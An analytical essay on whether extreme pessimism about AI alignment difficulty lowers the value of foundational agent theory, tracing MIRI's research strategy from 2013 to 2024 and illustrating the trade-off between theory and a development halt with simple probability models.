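# When extreme pessimism about AI alignment lowers the value of foundational theory

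## The argument that a problem can be too hard for theory to help

People who agree that AI alignment is a very hard problem draw opposite conclusions about how to respond. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, including when the system is more capable than people. Some researchers take the difficulty as a reason to begin with theory. They think someone should understand what an agent is, and what it means for an agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions, before anyone builds such a system. Others think the problem is so hard that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, will arrive long before the theory does, so effort should go into slowing AI down or governing it. This inference seems odd at first, since the difficulty of an important problem is ordinarily a reason to work on it.

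The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has acted on both views in turn. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, soon realised that such an AI might not share human values, and turned the organisation towards alignment. From 2013 its research centred on the mathematics underlying alignment. Today MIRI holds that human survival depends on an enforced global moratorium on superintelligence. It withdrew from technical research in three steps. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), dated 21 December, MIRI scaled back one research programme. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, announced that it had put policy first during 2023. On 14 June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team.

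Readers of the January 2024 announcement split along the same line. One reader of MIRI's post on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that if alignment work cannot go faster, work on AI capabilities has to go slower. On LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, another reader granted that the field looked stuck and wanted more foundational work. By this reader's count perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, much as physicists of the late nineteenth century shared a belief in absolute rest and spent decades hunting for the ether. Einstein's breakthrough then came quickly, and a breakthrough in alignment might too, perhaps within ten years. (The analogy is a generous one. Nobody had given the physicists a date to finish by.)

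These two readers agree that alignment looks hard but disagree about how long it will take. "Hard" can mean that a problem currently confuses everybody or that solving it will take decades of work, and only the second meaning supports the argument against theory. Alignment difficulty here therefore means the amount of research needed before anyone could build superintelligent AI safely, measured in years of work at the field's present rate.

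### What agent foundations studies

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its practitioners hope it will make powerful AI possible to understand and align. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

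Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's model AIXI describes an agent of his kind. It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it could never be part of any environment it considers. An exact model of Emmy's world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, and MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole of her. Emmy therefore can't follow the usual picture of rational belief, in which an agent starts with a list of complete possible worlds and crosses off those that the evidence contradicts, because she can't store even one of those worlds.

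An agent can have as much trouble choosing an action as forming beliefs. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is money. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent has full knowledge of its own source code and the world's, and it runs a simple program. It spends a long time searching for proofs about how much each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the five.

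The reason lies in a sentence, call it P: "if the agent takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing." Suppose there were a proof of P. The agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent does not take the ten. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can work this out for itself. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this situation. With $\Box P$ for "P is provable", it reads

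$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

If one can prove that P is true whenever it is provable, then one can prove P. P is therefore provable, so the agent finds the proof and does not take the ten dollars. More thinking does not help, because the error is self-confirming.

Demski and Garrabrant compare agent foundations to science, and most other alignment research to engineering. They do not claim that puzzles like the five-dollar one lead directly to particular failures in future machines. They worry that developers who build powerful systems with concepts that fail on so small a case will be poorly placed to understand what they have built. One problem in their survey, which is close to alignment itself, is how an agent could build a much more intelligent successor and be sure that the successor will not turn its intelligence against the agent. Anyone who argues that theory comes too late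 has to address whether AI development needs these particular insights, a long-debated question that Demski and Garrabrant leave aside.

### Five premises

Pieced together from several MIRI documents, the reasoning comes to this:

1. Building superintelligent AI safely takes mature theory, meaning theory developed far enough to change how engineers build a powerful system, or else something equally demanding.
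2. That theory is many years of work away.
3. The deadline, meaning the date on which somebody builds superintelligent AI if nothing stops them, comes sooner.
4. More theoretical work therefore barely changes the outcome. Its marginal value, the amount by which a little more of it raises the chance of a good outcome, is close to zero.
5. Slowing AI has a better chance of changing the outcome.

So effort should move from theory to slowing AI.

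The claim that alignment needs mature theory is a technical one, and *Embedded Agency* uses a simplified case to show why testing might not replace understanding. In this case, a program should only ever print 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and an inspector who cannot read code can only watch the output. Some programs of any given length print 1 for an enormous time and then print 0. To be certain of a program, the inspector has to wait as long as the slowest of these takes, and that wait grows with the program's length faster than any computable function. This result is about arbitrary programs, and a trained network is not one, so it does not show that tests of real systems teach little. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk posted on LessWrong in August 2025, gives a more everyday example, in which an employer hands a candidate power in a board game while he knows he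 is being watched, and learns nothing about what he would do with real power. The same passage also raises a difficulty for theory, because a theory of a superintelligence's behaviour could be fully tested only once the superintelligence had a genuine chance to take over, and by then a mistake is fatal.

Plenty of researchers reject the technical claim outright. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues bluntly that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often from crude tricks, and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. For someone who believes this, theory has low value regardless of the deadline or how pessimistic they are about alignment.

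The argument rests on forecasts of how long alignment will take and when superintelligence will arrive, and the gap between them matters more than either number. *The Problem* says that alignment could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". In autumn 2023, a poll of most of MIRI's researchers asked when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level breadth. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow soon after. If a generation of researchers is 25 years and alignment takes two of them, theory needs 50 years and has about 9. Even if theory needed half as long and had twice as much time, it would still come too late, because it would need 25 years and have 18. But if theory needs only the LessWrong reader's ten years, it arrives at almost the same time as superintelligence.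 The argument then loses most of its force, because a little more work or luck could decide which comes first.

An estimate in years at the present rate of progress also doesn't settle whether that rate could change. More money is the obvious way to raise it, but MIRI doubts that money would be enough. Someone would have to find the few experts who can recognise a sound solution, when many other people have strong incentives to oversell their own, and MIRI thinks there are too few such experts to run a crash programme. AI systems that do alignment research might raise the rate much further, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that it would still matter how much time those systems had before the deadline.

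The conclusion that theory has a marginal value near zero follows only if theory that is unfinished at the deadline is worth very little and the deadline stays where it is. If partial theory already helps engineers avoid some mistakes, it has value before it is finished. If the deadline moves later, work that would have come too late may come in time.

How far the deadline moves depends on the kind of restraint. A slowdown lowers the pace of AI development, while a halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more powerful AI. In the example above, a slowdown that doubled the remaining time would turn 9 years into 18, still far short of the 50 needed to develop the theory. Only a long halt would close that gap. MIRI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over the means of producing it, until such systems can be aligned. As a first step,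 it wants an "off switch", the legal and technical machinery that would let governments shut down frontier AI projects.

The remaining claim is that slowing AI has a better chance of working than theory does. Accepting it doesn't require optimism about governments. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, and that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of a team's work raises the chance of survival by one in a million if spent on theory and by one in a hundred thousand if spent on policy. Policy is then ten times the better use of the year, although both will almost certainly fail. The argument's weakness is that it depends on comparing two tiny guesses. The more pessimistic the forecaster, the smaller both guesses become, and an error far too small for anyone to notice can reverse their ranking.

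This pattern of argument can apply to problems other than alignment. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* applies similar reasoning to the problems that would remain after alignment, including unsettled questions of philosophy. It recommends laying the groundwork now for a pause if the plan is to stop AI development before those questions overtake humanity.

### Three conclusions that people run together

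Accepting all five premises does not show that theory is worthless, because a theory that can do nothing if superintelligence is built in nine years could still help a great deal if development stops for fifty. In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's June 2024 announcement, a MIRI staff member drew this distinction with a grid that sorted projects by whether they would have high value without a pause or with one. He considered the existence of agent foundations research "net-positive", although MIRI's leadership no longer had enough hope in it to support it.

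The premises bear on the narrower claim that more theory is currently worth less than more governance work. Even that claim depends on how people would use the time gained through governance. One commenter in the same discussion asked why an organisation that wants a pause would not also fund the research that the pause is meant to allow. Another proposed maximising the product of the length of the delay and the rate of alignment insights. Under that rule, delay and research are each worthless without the other, and each gains value as the other grows, so the rule gives little reason to drop either. An advocate of a long halt could reply that if the halt lasts for decades, most of the research can happen during it, so the urgent task is to secure the halt. That reply is a good one if the halt happens, but it also assumes that researchers with the right skills will still be around to resume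 the work.

One organisation can be right to stop doing theory even if the world as a whole should put more effort into it, because the organisation has a particular staff, a limited budget and a reputation that all its projects share. A commenter who welcomed MIRI's split from its agent foundations team gave two reasons of this kind, which would hold even if alignment were easy. MIRI could take more controversial political positions without tying the researchers to them, and the researchers could more easily raise money from people who dislike MIRI's politics.

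## 2013 to 2016: why difficulty first counted in favour of theory

In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would put less effort into telling the public about AI risk and would turn to Friendly AI math research. "Friendly AI" was its name for a stably self-improving AI with humane values, close to what people now call an aligned superintelligence. MIRI (2013) justified the change mostly by what a small charity could do with its money, and less by any argument that the theory would take decades and so had to begin at once.

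MIRI thought more outreach might achieve little, and centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do it with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Research into strategy (how AI might develop, and which interventions would help) seemed valuable, but very few people could do it well, so extra money would not produce much of it. Mathematics looked like a better use of money. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of the subject, a workshop cost about 5,000 dollars, and a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting a chain of contested claims about AI. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organisation produced roughly as much public research on Friendly AI that year as in all its earlier years combined.

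The April plan also divided the open problems into mathematical ones, which people could already state precisely, and philosophical ones, such as how to extrapolate human values, which were still too confusing to state that way. MIRI hoped the philosophical problems would become mathematical over time, as the concept of information did when Claude Shannon formalized it in 1948. For the moment it chose the mathematical problems, partly because good philosophy was hard to get by spending money. So it started where it could see how to make progress, and it did not estimate how long all the work would take.

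### The case for starting early

An argument from difficulty came two months later. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether humanity would be safer if the world economy grew more slowly. He thought the most likely reason for failing to get Friendly AI was "the total serial research depth" that a theory of stable self-improvement would require. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Ten teams can write ten parts of a program in the time one team takes to write one part, but they can't prove ten theorems any faster than one team can if each theorem uses a definition found while proving the last. Extra funding near the deadline therefore can't make up for starting this kind of research late.

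Yudkowsky thought that ordinary AI development, by contrast, was work many people could do in parallel. Unfriendly AI, according to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". An economic boom that funded more of both kinds of research would then help unfriendly AI more. In 2013, this gave supporters of theory a reason to want AI delayed. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky wishing for a world in which unfriendly AI would arrive by default in 2055 rather than 2035, because the research could then go at a calmer pace and still succeed.

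Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave a numerical example of the race in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and the world currently does 10 units a year of the first and 1 unit a year of the second. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, the safety researchers have done only 100 units by then, a twentieth of what they need. Growth makes unfriendly AI arrive sooner without changing the ratio of the two efforts. Slower growth therefore helps only if extra years are useful in themselves, either because some research steps have to wait for others or, as Dai had in mind, because there is more time for something to change the ratio.

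Yudkowsky's conclusion relied heavily on serial depth, and critics challenged it on several grounds. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argued that economic progress should make work in any given area less parallel, which would give a relative advantage to projects that parallelize badly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that the argument needed many claims to be true at once, including that AI would arrive quite soon and that a theory of stable goals would be the main factor in whether it was friendly. A later LessWrong thread, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, cites an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the premise about parallel work as well. Nobody in these exchanges measured serial depth. The claim of serial depth is more plausible for definitions and proofs than for experiments, so how much it supports an early start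 depends on whether alignment needs mature theory.

Yudkowsky had another reason to want theory early. In October 2013 he and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained their strategy to three sceptical visitors: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the published transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of going to an AI project thirty years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results it could use to make its AI safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from a program that only has to solve a problem cheaply. If they were right, the theory has to be ready when the builders choose their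 design, some years before superintelligence arrives.

Steinhardt suggested that the more technical safety work people have done, the later they can add it when building a system. On that view, late theory still has some value, but people need more of it. Amodei asked whether a vision system trained with ordinary statistical methods would already make a Friendly AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use one if its algorithm was well understood and it made no policy decisions. He objected to using such methods in the parts of a system that choose actions or rewrite the system itself. One wrong self-modification could permanently change the system's purpose, and thousands of successful trials in simulation are weak evidence about the first trial in the real world.

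Muehlhauser had several other reasons for backing the mathematics. He expected nobody else to do it. He also thought that technical problems attracted stronger minds than strategy did, and that only people who tried to build the systems would answer some strategic questions. In a note to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he wrote that he was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build Friendly AI itself, and the two had to compromise on the wording of the mission statement. Most of Muehlhauser's reasons would hold whether the theory took ten years or a hundred.

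The fullest case for theory came at the end of the following year. On 23 December 2014 MIRI released a research agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The final version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), uses the history of computer chess to explain why theory should precede building. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because each step a calculating machine takes follows necessarily from the last, and no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the ends. No computer can search the full tree, but every practical chess program approximates that search, and without the idea it would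 be hard to say why a given shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to develop a similar theory for general intelligence.

They admitted that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but argued that this order is too dangerous when a mistake can kill people. They supported this with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which a search program was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of the circuit board into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. The example shows that a search can exploit features its designers left out of their model, but not that a theory of agents would have listed those features in advance.

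Soares and Fallenstein chose the agenda's problems with four filters. A problem had to allow progress today, be short of researchers, help with alignment in particular, and be unsafe to hand over to AI systems later. The last filter bears on timing. They thought it would be risky to delegate a crucial task before people understood exactly what it was, since people might ask for the wrong thing. But they thought humans first needed only enough theory to build a minimal reliable system, if people could then trust that system to help with the rest.

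MIRI preferred basic concepts to engineering because little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would work. Soares and Fallenstein thought such systems were probably decades away. They accepted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant but judged that making no preparations was the bigger risk. They expected that understanding solutions to the problems in their agenda would help them design safer systems, whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred. That benefit depends on finding the solutions in time, which researchers may well do in a hundred years but might not in ten. The agenda does not estimate how long the work would take. One reader, in the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI at all. He thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and that even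 a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

### Reasons to wait

Researchers don't always need to start on a hard problem immediately. If a theory needs thirty years and the deadline is sixty years away, they can wait, and they may do better by waiting. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that direct research on a particular risk is, other things equal, worth more the closer the risk is. His reason was what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far ahead which work will be useful. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may later learn that the danger lay in another part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected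 value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training is useful for the rest of a career, and an hour of recruiting might yield a hundred hours of other people's work. Ord also listed serial depth, where each step has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper. This was Yudkowsky's consideration, and Ord was least sure of it. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, far less than several decades.

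Ord's advice assumed a distant deadline. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. He made exceptions for early research on the technical problems that would show whether the risk was credible, win the subject academic respect or keep a movement alive. These exceptions fit MIRI's April 2013 reasons well, since MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because mathematicians would take it seriously, but they don't support the view that the theory itself was urgent. A deadline of ten years would remove most of Ord's reason for waiting, because the researchers would already be close to the problem.

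### Problems of unknown difficulty

In the essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a simple mathematical model of how a problem's difficulty affects the value of researching it. He gives each problem a threshold D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the whole problem. He focuses on problems where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D, such as fusion power or writing down a concrete description of human values. As a rough test, a problem is of this kind if there is no number X for which one would put more than a 30% chance on D lying between X and ten times X.

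For such a problem he suggests spreading belief evenly on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. D is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The chance that z units of work are enough is the fraction of the scale that they cover:

$$P(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

The marginal value of work, in the sense of the chance that one more unit solves the problem, is the slope of this curve:

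$$\frac{dP}{dz} = \frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}$$

If people have already spent z units without success, they can rule out everything below z, and the chance for the next unit rises to

$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

Every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. If D could be anything from 1 year to 1,000, going from 10 years of work to 20 adds 10 percentage points, and so does going from 100 to 200. A model that assumes even less, a Pareto distribution, gives nearly the same rule, with a constant divided by z.

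Pessimism has little effect here because the formula depends on difficulty only through its logarithm. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt applied the formula to fusion. He assumed that the world spends 5 billion dollars a year on it, that success would bring 1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time people have spent a hundred times today's resources. On these assumptions, each extra dollar returns about 22 dollars. Someone a hundred times more pessimistic, who puts the even chance at ten thousand times today's resources, would still estimate a return of about 11 dollars. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same reasoning and lists exceptions, including problems that may have no solution even in theory, such as teleportation.

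Cotton-Barratt knew that pessimism lowers the value of research more when people are sure they are nowhere near the range of efforts that could succeed, as with sending humans to other stars. The even spread then no longer describes what they believe, so he multiplies the result by a correction factor that can fall almost to zero. The case against theory needs something like this correction. Alignment also differs from fusion, where a year's delay loses the world a year of cheap power. On MIRI's view, a theory of alignment that arrives a year after superintelligence is worth nothing. Near the end of the essay, Cotton-Barratt asked what would change if difficulty followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, instead of an even spread, and with a fixed deadline the result changes a good deal.

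### A model with a deadline

The model below is an illustration built for this purpose, and none of these writers published it. Theory needs D years of work at the field's present rate. Nobody knows D, but its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 1 around a median m. Someone who believes this is about two-thirds sure that D lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and 95% sure that it lies within a factor of seven. Superintelligence arrives in T years. The outcome is good only if the field has done D years of work by then. If the field works at r times its present rate, the chance of success is

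$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(rT/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. The table gives this chance for a deadline of 10 years and for the same deadline after a 30-year halt, during which research on theory continues.

| Median work needed | 10 years: present rate | 10 years: doubled rate | Gain from doubling | 40 years: present rate | 40 years: doubled rate | Gain from doubling |
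|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 95% | 99% | 4 points | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.1 points |
| 20 years | 24% | 50% | 26 points | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| 200 years | 0.14% | 1.07% | 0.9 points | 5.4% | 18.0% | 12.6 points |

Without a halt, the value of doubling the field first rises with difficulty and then falls. Doubling adds little if the theory probably needs 2 years, because the field will almost certainly finish anyway, or if it probably needs 200, because the field will almost certainly fail even at twice the rate. The value peaks at 27 points, when the median is about 14 years. MIRI's view in 2013 and the case against theory can therefore both be right, because the case for theory strengthens as the problem goes from easy to hard and disappears as it goes from hard to hopeless. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, found a related pattern for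 existential risk in general, where pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing the risk.

(The 0.9 points in the bottom row look better in other units. They multiply the odds of success nearly eightfold, which counts for a lot on the log-odds scale that Yudkowsky later adopted.)

A halt changes the values of D for which doubling the effort matters. Without a halt, the field gets through 10 years of work at its present rate or 20 at the doubled rate, so doubling changes the outcome only if D lies between 10 and 20. With a 30-year halt, it gets through 40 or 80, so doubling matters only if D lies between 40 and 80. When the median is 20, D is more likely to fall in the lower range, and the halt reduces the benefit of doubling from 26 points to 16. When the median is 200, D is far more likely to fall in the upper range, and the halt raises the benefit from 0.9 points to 12.6. Delay and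 theory are therefore substitutes in the first case, meaning that more of one makes the other worth less, and complements in the second, meaning that each makes the other worth more.

The switch comes at a median of about 28 years. Beyond that, theory and a halt each make the other more valuable. At a median of 200 years, a halt alone adds about 5 points and doubling the field alone adds 0.9, but the two together add nearly 18. Critics of MIRI stressed this kind of complementarity in 2024. It doesn't show that anybody should fund theory before securing a halt, because if only one of the two is possible, the halt adds more. But even an unlikely halt can matter to the value of theory. With a median of 200 years and a 7% chance of a halt, about half of the expected gain from doubling the field comes from futures in which the halt happens. If the chance is 1%, those futures contribute only about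 an eighth of the gain.

These results also depend on how sure the pessimist is. Even with a median of 50 years, the time that two generations of researchers would take, and a deadline of 10, doubling the field raises the chance of success from 5.4% to 18.0%, a gain of 12.6 points. (The numbers match part of the table's bottom row because only the ratio of work done to work needed matters.) The gain approaches zero only if the forecaster expects centuries of work or is much more certain about the 50 years. If σ is 0.5, for instance, the gain falls to about 3 points.

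Cotton-Barratt's test for real ignorance has the opposite effect. It allows at most a 30% chance that D lies within any tenfold range, and in the model above the most likely such range holds 75%. To pass the test, the bell curve has to be three times as wide, with σ about 3. A doubling is then worth 7 points if the median is 2 years, 9 points if it is 20 and 6 points if it is 200, so the estimate of difficulty hardly matters. So a person who says that nobody has any idea how hard alignment is can't consistently dismiss theory on the grounds that alignment is very hard. That argument requires confidence about the difficulty, which needs its own evidence.

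### An uncertain deadline

Assuming a fixed date for superintelligence is also falsely precise. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a partial reply to Ord, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that uncertainty about the date favours doing direct work sooner. If superintelligence comes early, only the people working now will have had a chance to deal with it, so each of them contributes a larger share of the total effort. And if returns diminish as his logarithmic rule implies, a unit of work is worth more when less other work has been done.

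Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. He estimated the relative value of working on each case by combining three ratios: how likely each case is, how relevant today's work would be to it, and how much total effort it would eventually receive, with less effort making added work more valuable. The median guesses of a few colleagues at his institute made the soon case about a fifth as likely as the later one, work on it 1.5 times as relevant, and the total effort on it a tenth as large. Together, these made work on the soon case about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work tomorrow, work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses varied so much that switching from one colleague's to another's could reverse the answer, and Cotton-Barratt took them as weak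 evidence for putting more effort into the soon case.

Cotton-Barratt's reasoning assumes diminishing returns, but for a very hard problem the returns may increase at first. In the log-normal model with a median of 20 years, one extra year of work adds about 3.1 percentage points to the chance of success if the deadline leaves 10 years and 0.8 if it leaves 40. The work is then about four times as valuable under the early deadline, as his rule implies. With a median of 200 years, the extra year adds 0.05 points under the early deadline and 0.28 under the late one, so someone that pessimistic should aim theoretical work at the futures with the most time.

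Uncertainty about the deadline also makes theory worth more to the pessimist. Suppose people are as unsure of the deadline as of the difficulty, so that the deadline follows its own bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a median of 10 years. At a median difficulty of 200 years, doubling the field is then worth 3.5 points, compared with 0.9 when the deadline is certain. Most of the increase comes from the chance that superintelligence takes much longer than expected. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues generally for planning around such uncertainty with a portfolio of work spread over many possible dates.

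### What the model leaves out

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If Yudkowsky was right about serial depth, twice as many people might get through the decisive steps hardly any faster, and no amount of funding would achieve the gains in the table. Calendar time would be the scarce input, which strengthens the case for a halt. It also strengthens the case for starting the serial work now, unless the halt is so long that starting late would do no harm.

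The model also assumes that a halt only adds time. A halt might slow theory as well, by driving off funders who think the emergency is over or by denying researchers more advanced systems they could learn from. The LessWrong reader who wanted safety and capability to develop together would expect such a slowdown. A halt might also speed theory up, if people who now build AI systems switched to working on it. Progress in theory can also change the deadline. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on their problems might make it easier to design intelligent systems in general, though they thought it would help much more with aligned ones. If better theory also speeds up AI, some of the gain from doubling the field is lost.

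The model's most questionable assumption may be its all-or-nothing threshold, which gives 49 years of progress on a 50-year problem the same value as none. Cotton-Barratt instead treated research fields as collections of many problems, and expected their benefits to grow roughly with the logarithm of the effort. If theory is like that, even a forecaster who was sure that finishing it would take centuries could have reason to fund the first decade. The model could also overvalue theory, because it assumes that finishing the theory is enough. The people building superintelligence would still have to know about it, believe it and accept any delay it imposed.

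The table also doesn't show what it would take to double the field or bring about a 30-year halt, so the case against theory still depends on comparing two guesses at very small numbers.

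## 2017 to 2020: the research programme MIRI gave up

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now considered an early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) more likely than they had before. Money and talent were flowing into AI. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had gone in a few months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, without a large conceptual advance. The revision was modest, and staff still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist in 2035. But it already affected their choice of research, because with less time, some lines of work were unlikely to produce results before AGI arrived, and the first AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the day.

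MIRI responded with a second, more ambitious technical programme. In its year-end fundraiser, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. The fundraiser raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors.

### A route around gradient descent

The new programme grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained the programme's aims at length but deliberately left out the technical details.

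Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. They choose how the network is scored, but they don't design the internal mechanisms that produce a good score. Soares thought that an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made today's systems much more robust. He compared gradient descent to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced people who eat ice cream and use birth control. Evolution produced general intelligence without any understanding of how it works, and he worried that AI developers could do the same.

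So MIRI looked for a different foundation. It wanted an optimization method, a way of searching for whatever scores best by some measure, that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but that people could understand and direct from the start. It hoped to find parts of thinking that programmers could make transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. It also planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into software. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language that checks whether a program's parts fit together before it runs, and often thought about that code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such checks.

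None of this research had to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or convenience. Soares said the new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. This made the research easier to begin, but a success would have been harder to use, because the companies closest to AGI would have had to give up a method that worked for one that was safer and possibly much slower.

MIRI's immediate aim was what Soares called deconfusion, which he defined as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he was as confused about infinity as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been, but by twenty he no longer was, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages of notebooks with his findings on electromagnetism, which James Clerk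 Maxwell later put into three lines of mathematics. Soares hoped MIRI could reach something like Maxwell's stage in time to pass the understanding on to whoever was about to build AGI.

Agent foundations had the same aim as the new work, and Soares said that readers who disliked the first would probably dislike the second. The practical difference was who could help. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual type of mathematician. It now believed it could turn good software engineers' time into progress, which was a large attraction with a deadline approaching. Soares still expected the central task, stating precisely what the alignment problem is, to be serial in the sense that Yudkowsky had described in 2013. The programme was therefore partly a bet that adding people could speed up serial research.

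### Results that stayed inside MIRI

MIRI kept most of this research private by default. Staff would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they saw a specific benefit to safety. MIRI had explained in 2017 that publishing might bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment research.

To show why the danger was hard to judge, Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which shows how large an error could be but does not help anyone compute faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat on its own, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. A new insight about alignment might resemble either one, and nobody could say which in advance. Soares also gave more ordinary reasons. Writing papers took time, half-formed ideas were of little use to others,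 and researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial costs, including weaker feedback from outside, fewer chances to try out collaborators and more trouble raising money. The last of these may have come quickly. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the campaign raised about 601,000 dollars towards a target of a million. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the secrecy or that, without more published research, they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other charities. (MIRI listed this among eight possible explanations, one of which was the price of cryptocurrency.)

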